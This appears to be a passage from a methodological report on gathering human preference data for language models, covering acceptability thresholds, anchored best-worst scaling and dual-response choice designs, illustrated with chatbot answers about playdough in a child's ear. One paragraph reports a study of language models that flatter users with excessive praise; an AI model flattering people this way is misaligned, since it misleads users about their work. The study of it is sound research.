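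With fewer judgments, the analyst can assume that people's thresholds follow a normal distribution and pull each person's estimate towards the group average. If the standard deviation of thresholds across people is 0.5, a person's own answers carry as much weight as the group average after about six judgments near the line. With only one judgment per person, the analyst can't separate differences between people from moment-to-moment fluctuation, because both add to the noise.

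Fitting one threshold to everyone can badly misrepresent a divided group. Suppose half the judges of responses A and B now have a threshold of −0.5 and the other half 2.5, which keeps the average at 1. The lenient judges accept A 84% of the time and the strict ones 2% of the time, so the overall rate is 43%. A model with one threshold would place A only 0.17 below it, as if most judges were nearly undecided, but few of them are. It would also estimate the distance between A and B as 0.32 instead of 0.7. Separate thresholds would correct both errors, but the developer would still have to decide whose threshold to use.

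Strict and lenient evaluators often rank items similarly. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on the decisions of European executives, the ten most critical and ten most lenient evaluators produced consistent rankings of the models.

One person's line of acceptability can also move. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored the same neutral response to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. With a cutoff of 70, the response would have been acceptable on only one of those occasions. The paper selected this case from among inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show how common such jumps are, but it suggests that they are likely on questions where several standards could apply.

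### Do absolute and comparative judgments fit one scale?

The joint model assumes that people use the same impression of quality for both tasks. Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, tested a similar assumption. They had 145 people rate 20 abstract paintings from −10 ("totally dislike") to 10 ("totally like"), choose the one they liked better in each of the 190 possible pairs, and then rate the paintings again. A Bradley-Terry model fitted the choices well. It gave each painting a liking score u, with the odds of choosing A over B equal to u(A)/u(B). The paintings' average ratings rose with the logarithm of u, which explained 89% of the variance in the ratings made before the comparisons and 97% in those made afterwards.

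Kattner and Gast conclude that ratings are not proportional to liking, but their result is encouraging for anchoring. The logarithm of u is the Bradley-Terry score, so the average ratings lay close to a straight line when plotted against the scores. Mikhailiuk and colleagues assume this linear relationship. However, it holds for averages over the whole group, and individuals may have been less consistent.

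In a second experiment, with 20 photographs of faces, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model didn't fit the choices until Kattner and Gast counted the gender of the face as a separate attribute. The zero point also moved. People who rated the faces twice gave an average of −0.38 before the comparisons and 1.47 after them, although the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.97. The average rating of the paintings rose too, from −0.32 to 0.56, possibly because people come to like what they have seen before. If annotators of language-model responses drift in the same way, an acceptability line set at the start of a project won't match one set at the end, even when the rankings agree.

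For language-model responses, the evidence looks much worse. In *Peering Through Preferences*, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, about the same as the 58% for people. These figures are high partly because they count a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement. The pairs that produced disagreements were also closer in quality than the rest, and a Thurstonian model predicts frequent reversals for close pairs because small fluctuations are enough to change the winner.

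Part of the conflict between ratings and rankings is ordinary noise, since people also contradict themselves when the format stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Someone who independently chose a given response with 80% probability each time would also repeat their choice 68% of the time. Participants repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when their original preference was slight.

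Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons probably isn't random noise. The annotators in *Peering Through Preferences* tended to give higher ratings to denser responses, but to prefer accuracy when they saw two responses together. More data would not average out this difference, and a model with one mean per response can't represent it. The evaluation format also affected how much training seemed to help. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people evaluated the picks by comparison, those of the comparison-trained model had an 11.2-point advantage over the original model, and those of the rating-trained model had a 5.3-point advantage. When people evaluated them by rating, the advantages were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

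AI judges show a similar mixture of coarse scales, noise and real inconsistency. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found conflicts between an AI judge's five-point scores and its own comparisons in 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28% for GPT-4o, again counting equal scores as a conflict if the judge preferred one response. Using a 100-point scale and averaging over the scores that the judge considered possible reduced the rates to 15% and 23%, so coarse scoring explains a good part of Llama's conflicts but only a small part of GPT-4o's. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) examined AI judges that change their verdict when the order of two texts changes. Most of these reversals involved close pairs, but every judge also reversed its verdict on some pairs that teachers had ranked far apart.

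An AI judge's scores may also be a poor guide to where the line of acceptability falls. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), some judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, so a cutoff at the middle of the scale would accept most of the responses they scored. That isn't necessarily wrong, because a good response can lose a comparison. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a problem. It tested four models on passages graded for their relevance to a search query. In nearly a third of comparisons between a "best" and an "unacceptable" passage, the models failed to separate the two consistently, which a threshold can't correct.

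Ratings may contain information that comparisons lack. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), an AI judge scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The overall correlation came largely from differences between prompts, which comparisons within a prompt cannot measure. The judge also gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. In a test with two responses per prompt, picking the higher score captured 21% of the gain from perfect selection, while asking the judge to compare the responses directly captured 61%. These results suggest using comparisons to order the responses and absolute judgments to set their level. This approach would work only if a prompt's high scores reflect good responses, and not a judge's tendency to score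 some kinds of prompt generously.

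## Anchored best-worst scaling

Market researchers can collect comparisons and absolute judgments in the same survey by adding a short question that locates the acceptability line to best-worst scaling. Jordan Louviere developed best-worst scaling in the late 1980s.

### From picks to scores

In a best-worst task, a person sees a few items at a time, usually four or five, and picks the best and the worst. Suppose an annotator sees four answers to the parent who asked about playdough in a child's ear. C and D are the real chatbot answers, and A and B are hypothetical:

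- A: leave the playdough alone and take the child to a doctor.
- B: take the child to a doctor, with no warning against trying to remove the playdough first.
- C: pull the playdough out with tweezers.
- D: gently shake the child's head with the ear facing down.

The annotator picks A as the best and D as the worst. These two picks settle five of the six pairs, as *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) points out. A beats the other three answers, and B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C remains open. The tweezers answer has therefore won a comparison, although following it could puncture the child's eardrum.

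A full survey shows each item several times, grouped with different items. In *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, Orme (2018) writes that each person typically sees eight to fifteen sets, with each item preferably appearing two or three times. (Bryan Orme works for Sawtooth Software, which sells software for such surveys.) The simplest score for an item is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst. If people pick an item as best in six of its eight appearances and never pick it as worst, it scores 0.75.

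These scores run from −1 to 1, but zero is not an acceptability line. Every set has exactly one best and one worst item, so if all items appear equally often, their scores average zero whether the items are excellent or terrible. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025) trained and evaluated a reward model on rankings from annotators who picked the most and least humorous memes in small groups. If a group contained no funny memes, one meme still counted as the most humorous.

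Researchers who want more than a count usually fit a logit model, which gives each item a score u. For the set above,

P(A is picked as best) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B) + e^u(C) + e^u(D))

P(D is picked as worst) = e^−u(D) / (e^−u(A) + e^−u(B) + e^−u(C) + e^−u(D))

With only two items, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the scores of A, B, C and D are 2, 0.5, −1 and −2.5. Annotators then pick A as best 78% of the time and D as worst 78% of the time. Lowering all four scores by 3 changes neither percentage, so best-worst data, like ordinary comparisons, do not determine where zero lies on the scale.

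Best-worst scaling is more reliable than rating scales. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowdworkers judge how positive 3,207 English words and phrases are, once on a scale from −4 to 4 and once by best-worst scaling, with the same number of annotations for each method. They then randomly split each method's annotations in half and compared how the two halves ranked the terms. The rank correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only 30% of the annotations. The gap was much wider for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", with correlations of 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

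Kiritchenko and Mohammad count one best-worst answer as equal to one rating, even though the annotator has to read four items and make two picks. Orme estimates that a best-worst exercise can take about three times as long as a rating scale, so fewer annotations don't necessarily mean less work.

### Adding an imaginary item at zero

The two common anchored versions both add an imaginary item with a score of zero. Acceptable items beat it, and unacceptable items lose to it. The versions differ in how they determine which items beat it.

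Louviere's dual-response method adds a question after every set. *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual-Response* (Orme, 2009) describes the version for surveys about importance, in which people state whether all, some or none of the four items are important. An annotator could similarly state whether all, some or none of the four answers are acceptable. Market researchers also call the method indirect anchoring because the question is about the whole set, not each item.

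If the annotator answers "none", the analyst adds a contest among five items, the four answers and the zero item, which the zero item wins. The model gives this outcome the probability

P(the zero item is best) = 1 / (1 + e^u(A) + e^u(B) + e^u(C) + e^u(D))

With the scores above, the probability of a "none" answer is about 10%. If all four scores are 3 lower, it rises to 68%. A "none" answer is therefore evidence for the lower scores, although the picks of A and D are equally likely under both sets of scores. If the annotator answers "all", the analyst adds a five-item contest in which the zero item comes out worst.

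If the annotator answers "some", the analyst inserts the zero item into the two questions already answered, with no extra contest. A is still the best of the five, so it lies above the line, and D is still the worst, so it lies below. The positions of B and C remain unknown, because the annotator would give the same answers whether they accept A alone, A and B, A and C, or all three. The tweezers answer could therefore lie on either side of the line.

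Lattery proposes asking about each item directly. After the best-worst tasks, the person goes through the items and marks those that meet the standard. If the annotator marks A and B, the analyst adds one contest in which the zero item loses to A and B and another in which it beats C and D. The two methods would then give this information about the same four answers:

| Answer | Indirect: "some are acceptable" | Direct: annotator marks A and B |
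|---|---|---|
| A: see a doctor, leave it alone | above the line | above the line |
| B: see a doctor, no warning | unknown | above the line |
| C: tweezers | unknown | below the line |
| D: shaking | below the line | below the line |

The analyst can also pair every item with the zero item separately. Each pair then follows the Rasch formula for acceptability judgments, with the threshold at zero. Orme found that this coding made essentially no difference for dual response, while Lattery found that it spread the scores slightly further apart in the direct method.

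An existing rating scale can also supply the line. In an example from the documentation of Q, a survey-analysis program, people rated technology brands from 0 to 10 and also answered best-worst questions about them. The unanchored analysis fixed Apple's score at zero for both men and women, so it couldn't show whether either group thought well of Apple. Q's *Anchored MaxDiff* then puts zero at a rating of 7, which gives Apple a score of −0.50 among women and −0.68 among men. A developer who has already collected ratings could anchor comparisons this way, provided a particular rating means "acceptable".

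Ignoring "some" answers can distort the scores. Orme's original instructions left these answers out because they appeared to add no information, and Orme corrected the instructions in 2010. Lattery shows the effect of the omission on 163 people who judged whether 20 attributes were "very important". Of these people, 77 answered "all" at least once and "some" otherwise, so each of them considered some attributes less than very important. The original coding gave all 77 people positive scores for every attribute. It produced the pattern implied by people's answers (all positive, all negative or mixed) for 50 of the 163 people, compared with 162 for the corrected coding and 160 for the direct method. This check can't show whether the answers themselves were right. Developers could easily repeat the mistake by discarding "some" as an uninformative label, and the scores would then depend on the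 sets that annotators accepted or rejected as a whole.

### Testing the anchors

Orme tested dual response in a survey designed so that ordinary best-worst scaling would fail. In the first wave, in 2009, 111 people judged 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs, and Orme divided the features into the 12 most important ("stars") and the 12 least important ("dogs"). In the second wave, 225 new people saw either only stars or only dogs, in nine sets of four, and answered the dual-response question after each set. Because nobody in the second wave saw both lists, their answers could not place stars and dogs on a common scale without an anchor.

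The anchor connected the two groups' answers well. People who saw stars called all four features important in 44% of sets, compared with 16% for people who saw dogs. Before the best-worst tasks, Orme had asked half of each group to write down what mattered to them. Scores based only on these people's second-wave answers placed all 12 stars above all 12 dogs and had an R² of 0.95 with the first-wave scores. For people who had not written anything down, R² was 0.94.

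These figures overstate how well the method recovered individual scores, because when items fall into two groups, separating the groups is enough to produce a high R². In the half of the sample with an R² of 0.94, the dogs' scores matched their first-wave scores much less closely than the stars' did. The experiment also has no independent record of which features people considered important, so it shows that the anchor put the two lists in the right order but not that it placed zero correctly. The placement of zero may be wrong, since even people who saw only the least important features answered "all are important" slightly more often than "none are" (16% versus 12%).

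In a 2018 article, Orme tested the method with a line whose correct position was known. Orme showed 350 people the populations of nine European countries, then had them compare the countries by size from memory. Each person then said whether each of four countries, spread from the top to the bottom of their own ranking, had more or fewer than 50 million people. The anchored scores correctly placed the 50-million line between Italy (59 million) and Spain (46 million). This is encouraging because each person answered the anchor question for only four of the nine countries. But any line in that 13-million gap would have counted as correct. The anchor question was also factual, whereas two careful clinicians may disagree about whether an incomplete answer is acceptable.

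Lattery compared the two anchoring methods by having 569 people use both. The direct question always came last, but another 563 people who answered only the direct question gave similar results, so the order apparently didn't matter. In the 163-person group described above, each person saw 15 sets of four attributes. The two methods put an attribute on the same side of the line in 65% of cases. In 17% of cases, people accepted an attribute under the indirect method but rejected it under the direct one, and in 4% they did the opposite. In the remaining 15%, the indirect answers were inconsistent or never showed which side the attribute was on. With five attributes per set, that share rose to 21%, because people answered "some" more often.

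Lattery thinks people were stricter in the direct task because it listed ten attributes on a screen. "Very important" may have come to mean "very important compared with the others here". To test this, Lattery gave other groups only 12 of the 20 attributes. If people applied a fixed standard, removing attributes shouldn't have changed their verdicts on the rest. The verdicts changed under both methods, but considerably more under the direct one. In simulations, where artificial respondents had a fixed standard, the direct method nearly always did better. With real people, the direct method still gives a verdict on every item, but that verdict depends more on what else is on the list.

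### Real consequences

Neither test shows whether anchored scores predict what people do. In *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, Schramm and Lichters (2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 448 people interested in PlayStation 5 games. Each person saw 16 sets of four games with prices and picked the games they were most and least likely to buy. Half the participants had the direct anchor and half the indirect one, and in both cases the line separated games they would buy from games they wouldn't.

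Within each half, the researchers also varied whether the answers had consequences. Every participant had a one-in-40 chance of winning a prize, which could be a game plus whatever remained of €55 after paying for it. In the groups with consequences, a randomly drawn best-worst task could determine the prize. In the hypothetical groups, only the separate test choices at the end could do so. Those choices had real stakes for everyone, and three of them tested how often the anchored scores predicted which game, if any, a person would take:

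| Anchor | Consequences | Choices predicted correctly | Predicted a purchase, but the person declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Real | 64% | 10% |
| Indirect | Real | 66% | 10% |
| Direct | Hypothetical | 46% | 22% |
| Indirect | Hypothetical | 50% | 22% |

Real consequences raised the share of correct predictions by 16 to 18 percentage points, while the choice of anchor made no significant difference. The consequences applied to the best-worst picks too, so people may have ranked the games more carefully, and the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the line was more accurate. The last column is better evidence about the line. Without real consequences, people accepted games that they later declined to buy, and the scores overestimated demand about twice as often.

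Schramm and Lichters also found that the indirect method made buying nothing look more attractive, which contradicts the rule that direct anchoring is stricter. Among 17 options (the 16 games and no purchase), buying nothing ranked first or second in predicted probability with the indirect anchor, but fifth or thirteenth with the direct one. Lattery's study had found the opposite pattern for importance. The question format evidently moves the line, and the direction may depend on the subject.

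Some of this movement may come from inconsistent answers. About 70% of participants with the indirect anchor contradicted themselves at least once by implying in one set that they would buy a game and in another that they wouldn't. Each of the 16 games appeared four times, which left many chances to slip, so a single contradiction is not a serious fault. Only the anchor question can reveal such contradictions, and a developer would have to decide how to treat a response that the same annotator both accepted and rejected.

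### The return of yes-saying

The main objection to anchoring is that it brings back a problem that comparisons were supposed to remove. Some people approve of things more readily than others, which affects their answers about whether an item is good enough but not their best-worst picks. For this reason, in *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff*, Orme (2009) considers best-worst scaling especially useful for research across cultures. Sawtooth Software acknowledges in *Anchored MaxDiff*, a guide for users of its survey program, that anchoring gives up part of this advantage.

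Suppose two annotators pick the same best and worst answers in every set, but one usually adds "all are acceptable" and the other "none are acceptable". The anchored model will score every answer higher for the first annotator, but the scores can't distinguish between the second noticing dangers the first has missed and the first simply being more agreeable. Orme therefore calls the scores "anchored" rather than "absolute", since one person's threshold of importance may not match another's.

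Market researchers often group respondents by taste, but groups formed from anchored scores can differ mainly in how readily their members say yes. As a partial solution, Sawtooth Software recommends forming the groups from unanchored scores and then using the anchored scores to describe them. Brad and Angelina, the two imaginary respondents who rank the items in the same order, would then fall into the same group, and the anchored scores would show that she considers everything important and he considers nothing important.

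This keeps yes-saying from affecting the grouping, but not the description. If Angelina is merely more agreeable than Brad, the description will still present this as a difference in what matters to them. A marketer may be able to tolerate a slightly wrong description, but a language-model developer who wants to know whether the tweezers answer is acceptable needs an accurate line, which forming the groups differently doesn't provide. Estimating a separate threshold for each annotator would help, as long as the annotators judge some of the same responses.

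The way analysts report anchored scores can add to the confusion. Sawtooth Software offers a scale on which every score is positive and the line is at 100. With sets of four, the formula is

reported score = 400 · e^u / (e^u + 3)

An item at the line, with a raw score of u = 0, has a reported score of 100. If one annotator gives an answer a raw score of 2 and another gives it −2, the average is 0, which is on the line. The corresponding reported scores are 284 and 17, which average 151 and make the answer look comfortably acceptable. The reported scale compresses the scores of items that annotators reject, so enthusiastic annotators count for more in the average. A developer should therefore average the raw scores before converting them, or not convert them.

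### What annotators would have to do

Nobody seems to have used either anchored version to collect preferences between language-model responses, so its benefits and drawbacks there can only be inferred. The nearest case is *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that flatter their users. Two of the researchers used best-worst scaling to judge the intensity of praise in individual sentences. They also labelled the praise in 1,000 complete responses as warranted or excessive. The line between warranted and excessive praise depends on the situation, since "Great work!" may suit a five-year-old who solves a sum but not an engineer who does the same.

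Vennemeyer and colleagues set the line with a formula rather than a zero item. The formula estimates how much praise a contribution deserves, given its quality and the user's expected ability. They fitted it to some of the labels and counted any praise above the estimate as excessive. On the remaining labels, this measure separated excessive from warranted praise much better than GPT-5.4 did as a judge (0.919 versus 0.700, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The explicit line was clearly useful here, but where it fell depended on who was judging. The two researchers agreed fairly well on what was excessive (a Cohen's kappa of 0.742, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two experienced schoolteachers who judged responses without special training agreed less with each other (0.581) and less still with the researchers (0.454 on average).

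For ordinary preference data, suppose an annotator sees four responses to each prompt. The best-worst task requires two picks, and an anchor would add the following:

| Added question | Extra answers per prompt | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Are all, some or none acceptable? | 1 | after "some", the two middle responses |
| Is this response acceptable? (for each) | 4 | nothing |
| All, some or none? After "some", ask about the two middle responses | 1 or 3 | nothing |

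Across 1,000 prompts, the indirect question would add 1,000 answers, the direct one would add 4,000, and the combined version in the last row would fall in between. If each response had an independent 10% chance of being acceptable, annotators would answer "some" for about 34% of the prompts, and the combined version would add about 1,700 answers. If that chance were 50%, they would answer "some" for 87.5% of the prompts, and the combined version would add 2,750 answers.

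The indirect question is thus most informative when most responses are bad. If the electrocardiogram answers that clinicians graded in *Preferred, Not Safer* appeared in random sets of four, about 65% of the sets would contain no acceptable answer. An annotator who recognised this would answer "none", which would put all four responses below the line, including the one picked as best. When good and bad responses are mixed, the indirect question leaves the acceptability of more responses unknown. In the playdough example, the tweezers answer would still beat the shaking answer, and nothing would mark it as unacceptable.

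Developers who collect pairs could add the indirect question without this drawback. If only one of the two responses is acceptable, it must be the winner, so asking whether both, one or neither are acceptable places both responses relative to the line. This would require one extra answer per pair. Sawtooth Software points out that the indirect method gives complete information for pairs, although market researchers normally show larger sets.

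Market researchers have a shortcut for long lists, but it wouldn't transfer well to language-model responses. In Sawtooth Software's *MaxDiff anchoring*, the default is a single direct question at the end of the survey, covering about seven items that range from the person's favourite to their least favourite. One question is enough because the same items recur throughout the survey and the comparisons link them. Comparisons don't link responses to different prompts, so annotators would normally have to answer the anchor question again for each prompt.

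The time per question is also hard to predict. Orme's respondents spent about 3 extra seconds on each dual-response question, and Lattery's spent 4.3. Lattery's respondents took about 19 seconds to mark all 20 attributes in the direct task, compared with more than a minute for the 15 indirect questions. But these people were judging short phrases. Someone checking medical advice may have to look things up, and deciding whether an answer is safe could easily take longer than deciding which of two answers is worse.

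Lattery's findings about context suggest that annotators may judge a lesser-evil response acceptable because the alternatives are worse. For example, after reading that a parent should shake a child's head, an annotator may find the tweezers answer acceptable. Showing each response alone for the acceptability question would reduce this risk, but the annotator would have to read everything twice. A more concrete question, such as "Would you send this answer to the parent?", might also help.

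Even with that wording, annotators are in much the same position as the shoppers in the hypothetical groups, since they lose nothing by accepting the tweezers answer. If this makes them too lenient as well, the anchor will put some dangerous answers above the line. Developers could give annotators a stake in their judgments by having clinicians review a sample of the accepted answers and paying annotators more when the clinicians agree. The gaming experiment makes this worth trying, but vouching for medical advice differs from wanting a video game, so the effect might be smaller.

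## Dual-response choice and the option to choose nothing

In a choice experiment, people see several versions of a product and pick the one they would buy. Real shoppers can also buy nothing, and market researchers usually allow for this. In the single-response design, "none of these" is one of the options alongside the products. In the dual-response design, people first choose among the products and then say whether they would actually buy the one they chose. Both designs treat buying nothing as an outside option with a score of zero.

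An annotator comparing two chatbot answers could either choose between "A", "B" and "neither", or pick the better answer and then say whether it could be sent to the user.

### The information lost with each "none"

Someone who picks product B in the single-response design reveals that B is better than the other products and also good enough to buy. Someone who picks "none" reveals only that every product falls short, and the analyst learns nothing about which was the least bad. The usual logit model gives these picks the probabilities

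P(i is picked) = e^u(i) / (1 + Σ e^u(j))

P(none is picked) = 1 / (1 + Σ e^u(j))

where the sum runs over the products and the 1 is e^0, the outside option's share. Suppose the tweezers answer scores −2 and the shaking answer −3.1, which keeps them 1.10 apart. About 85 of 100 annotators then pick "neither", 11 pick the tweezers and 4 pick the shaking. The developer has to estimate the distance between the answers from 15 people.

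With dual response, all 100 annotators compare the answers, and 75 pick the tweezers. If the second question follows the Rasch formula with the threshold at zero, then

P(i is picked and accepted) = [e^u(i) / Σ e^u(j)] × [e^u(i) / (1 + e^u(i))]

For an answer that the annotator picks and then rejects, the second factor is 1 / (1 + e^u(i)). About 9 of the 75 annotators who picked the tweezers would accept that answer, as would 1 of the 25 who picked the shaking. Diener, Orme and Yardley (2006) acknowledge in *Dual Response "None" Approaches* that multiplying the two factors assumes the two responses are independent. That assumption is doubtful, because an annotator who sees nothing wrong with shaking a child's head is more likely both to pick that answer and to accept it.

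The advantage of dual response grows with the share of people who pick "none". Diener and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which, with 12% of picks going to "none", 130 people answering dual-response questions gave estimates as precise as 180 people answering single-response ones. At 33%, 130 people answering dual-response questions matched the precision of 290 answering single-response ones. *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006) confirmed in a simulation that such gains are possible. If about four pairs in five contain no acceptable answer, as with the electrocardiogram answers in *Preferred, Not Safer*, a single-response task would leave a developer with roughly 200 usable comparisons out of 1,000.

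The second question can also cover the whole set, as in "Would you buy any of these?" The second factor for a yes is then Σ e^u(j) / (1 + Σ e^u(j)). When the two factors are multiplied, the sums cancel and leave e^u(i) / (1 + Σ e^u(j)), the single-response formula. This version of dual response therefore adds information only when people reject the set.

Diener and colleagues recommend asking about the chosen product, which people find easier, but analysing the answers with the formula for "any". In two real surveys, this combination predicted the share of people choosing each product better than the formula for the chosen product did, with average errors of 3.0 against 6.1 in one and 2.7 against 3.4 in the other.

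That advice could misplace an acceptability line. Suppose annotators each pick one of three equally good answers, and half of them then reject the one they picked. Under the formula for the chosen answer, all three answers score 0, exactly on the line. Under the formula for "any", the acceptances are shared among the three answers, so each scores −1.10, below the line. Diener and colleagues say the right formula depends on how people actually decide. An annotator who says whether one answer could be sent is judging that answer, so the formula for the chosen answer seems to fit better.

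### When the options resemble one another

The logit model assumes that the random parts of people's impressions are independent across options. The ratio of two options' choice probabilities then doesn't depend on which other options are available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

An answer with a score of 0 loses to "none" half the time. If the developer adds a paraphrase with the same score, the model gives both answers and "none" equal probability, so the predicted share of "none" falls to a third. With four versions of the same advice, it falls to 20%. But an annotator who considers the advice dangerous will probably reject it in any wording, so the true share should stay close to half.

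The nested logit model corrects this by grouping the answers in a "nest" and letting impressions within the nest be correlated:

P(none is picked) = 1 / (1 + (Σ e^(u(j)/λ))^λ)

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the model is the ordinary one, and as λ approaches 0 the nest counts as a single option, as attractive as its best member. For equivalent answers that each score 0, the predicted share of "none" is:

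| Number of equivalent answers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 41% | 48% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% | 47% |

The analyst infers the scores from the observed share. If half the annotators reject all four versions, the ordinary model gives each one a score of −1.39, which implies that only 20% of annotators would accept it on its own. Responses sampled from the same policy often resemble one another, so the ordinary model would tend to score them too low.

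Estimating λ requires responses that appear in more than one set. If every prompt has a single pair, each new prompt adds two scores to estimate and only two independent proportions to estimate them from, so λ cannot be estimated as well. Asking about the chosen answer avoids the problem, because the annotator then compares the outside option with one answer, however many paraphrases they have seen.

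Brazell and colleagues tested the independence assumption in two choice experiments and found little systematic violation when they added or removed the no-choice option. This suggests that people's preferences among the products were much the same whether or not they could decline. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of near-duplicates, because adding "none" to a set differs from adding a second copy of an option already in it.

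### How forcing a choice changes it

Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson reached a less reassuring conclusion in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003). When people could decline to choose, options that were average on every attribute lost the most share, and people became less inclined to favour a compromise between two extremes. Dhar and Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want take the safe middle option when they must choose, and choose nothing when they are allowed to. The two results may be compatible, because their choice sets included an obvious compromise, but ordinary choice experiments may not. An annotator who has to choose between two bad answers might treat the vaguer one as the compromise.

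A "none" option can affect choices even when nobody picks it. Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that it makes people ask which options are acceptable and give more weight to attributes on which the options come close to their minimum needs. That could be an advantage for medical answers, since annotators who are free to reject both answers may look harder at safety, but a forced first question loses that advantage.

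The first question may leave out something that decides the second. Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, found that people applied a budget limit when they said whether they would buy, but not when they said which product they preferred. They could therefore prefer a product they couldn't afford. If someone then declines it, the analyst shouldn't conclude that the cheaper products were also unacceptable. (A model that allows for this budget limit made the estimates 30% more efficient than a standard single-response model.)

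Annotators might treat safety as Hung, Liu and colleagues' respondents treated affordability. An annotator might prefer a warm, detailed answer with one dangerous step to a curt instruction to see a doctor, and then say that the detailed answer couldn't be sent. A model that puts both judgments on one scale would place the curt answer further below the line, although it was the only safe one. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, about a fifth of the clinicians' picks had no advantage on any safety-related criterion, so this error is plausible. Telling annotators to put safety first when they compare would make it less likely, and asking them whether the losing answer could be sent would reveal it.

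### Does acceptability depend on the set?

In a 1992 experiment, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine a shop selling a popular Sony CD player for $99 in a one-day sale. When the Sony was the only player on offer, 66% said they would buy it and 34% preferred to wait and learn more. When the shop also had an inferior Aiwa player at its regular price of $105, 73% would buy the Sony and 24% would wait. Comparison with a worse option apparently made the Sony a little more acceptable, and the shaking answer might do the same for the tweezers answer.

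But a third version of the experiment shows that "wait" doesn't always mean "not good enough". When the alternative was a top-of-the-line Aiwa, reduced to $169, the share who would wait rose to 46%, although the Sony was as good a bargain as before. Dhar (1997) found in a series of studies that people put off choosing more often when the options are close in attractiveness. In Brazell and colleagues' choice experiments, however, the attractiveness of the set explained "none" better than the difficulty of the decision did. Difficulty should matter even less to annotators who have already made their pick and only have to decide whether to send it. But in a single-response task, annotators could choose "neither" to avoid deciding between two close options.

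A chatbot answer may gain less than a CD player does from being shown beside a worse option. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that the effect of an inferior decoy on choices mostly disappears outside stylised tasks in which numbers describe every attribute. Chatbot answers are prose, so the annotator has to work out how good they are. But an annotator who reads two answers to the same question can easily see one as a milder version of the other, and Lattery's respondents changed their verdicts on short phrases when the other phrases on the list changed.

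People may also take their standard from the options in front of them. Hung, Kurz and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining the no-choice option in conjoint analysis*, show that people who don't know what products cost infer market prices from the survey. This is most problematic for new kinds of product but sometimes happens with familiar ones. These inferences changed the estimated value of brands but not of other features. An annotator who has never seen good advice about objects stuck in ears could learn what to expect from the answers on the screen, and set the line of acceptability low if they are all bad. A written standard, or one example of an acceptable answer, would give the annotator something else to judge by.

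The effect of a set of options can change once people have picked one. In a study by Simonson, described in Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, students decided whether to buy jelly beans. Those who saw a large selection of flavours were nearly twice as likely to buy as those who saw ten. Among students who first picked a favourite flavour, the larger selection made buying slightly less likely. Perhaps picking a favourite led students to judge that flavour rather than the whole selection. If so, dual response may reduce the set's influence on the second answer, even though people must first compare the options.

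Dual response may also tempt people to defend their pick. People tend to rate an option more highly after choosing it, and *How Does Choice Distort Product Evaluations* (Brown and Feinberg, 2003) discusses evidence that the boost sometimes begins before the choice is final. Experiments have found more refusals with dual response than with single response, whereas there should be fewer if this boost were the main influence on the second answer.

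### Separating the two questions

The best evidence on this comes from *Two new features in Discrete choice experiments to improve willingness-to-pay estimation* (Schlereth and Skiera, 2017). One of its experiments, on tablet computers, randomly assigned people to different designs, with just over 200 people in each. In the separated version of dual response, people made all their forced choices before answering any of the purchase questions.

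| Design | Share of "none" | People who never chose "none" | People who always chose "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 22.7% | 32.7% | 3.3% |
| Dual response | 46.2% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| Separated dual response | 42.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Dual response raised the share of "none" choices from 15.8% to 29.4% in an experiment on basketball tickets and from 48.4% to 67.2% in one on video on demand.

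Some of this increase may come simply from asking two separate questions. A product wins a forced choice partly because it made a good impression at that moment, and if people form a fresh impression for the second question, it loses that advantage. For three equally attractive products, the logit model predicts that a 22.7% share of "none" under single response would rise to about 47% under dual response, even if people's standards stayed the same. Real products aren't equally attractive, so this calculation probably overstates the effect. Still, these results show no sign that people stick with a product because they have just chosen it.

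Moving the purchase questions to the end reduced the share of "none" only slightly. Schlereth and Skiera mention that Dhar and Simonson had also found fewer refusals after an artificial delay. The share of people who gave the same answer every time fell more, from 22% to 7%. Such answers give only a bound on a person's threshold. In the single-response group for basketball tickets, 56% never chose "none", and the model estimated that one person would pay €312 for a ticket, although nobody in that group had named a figure above €60.

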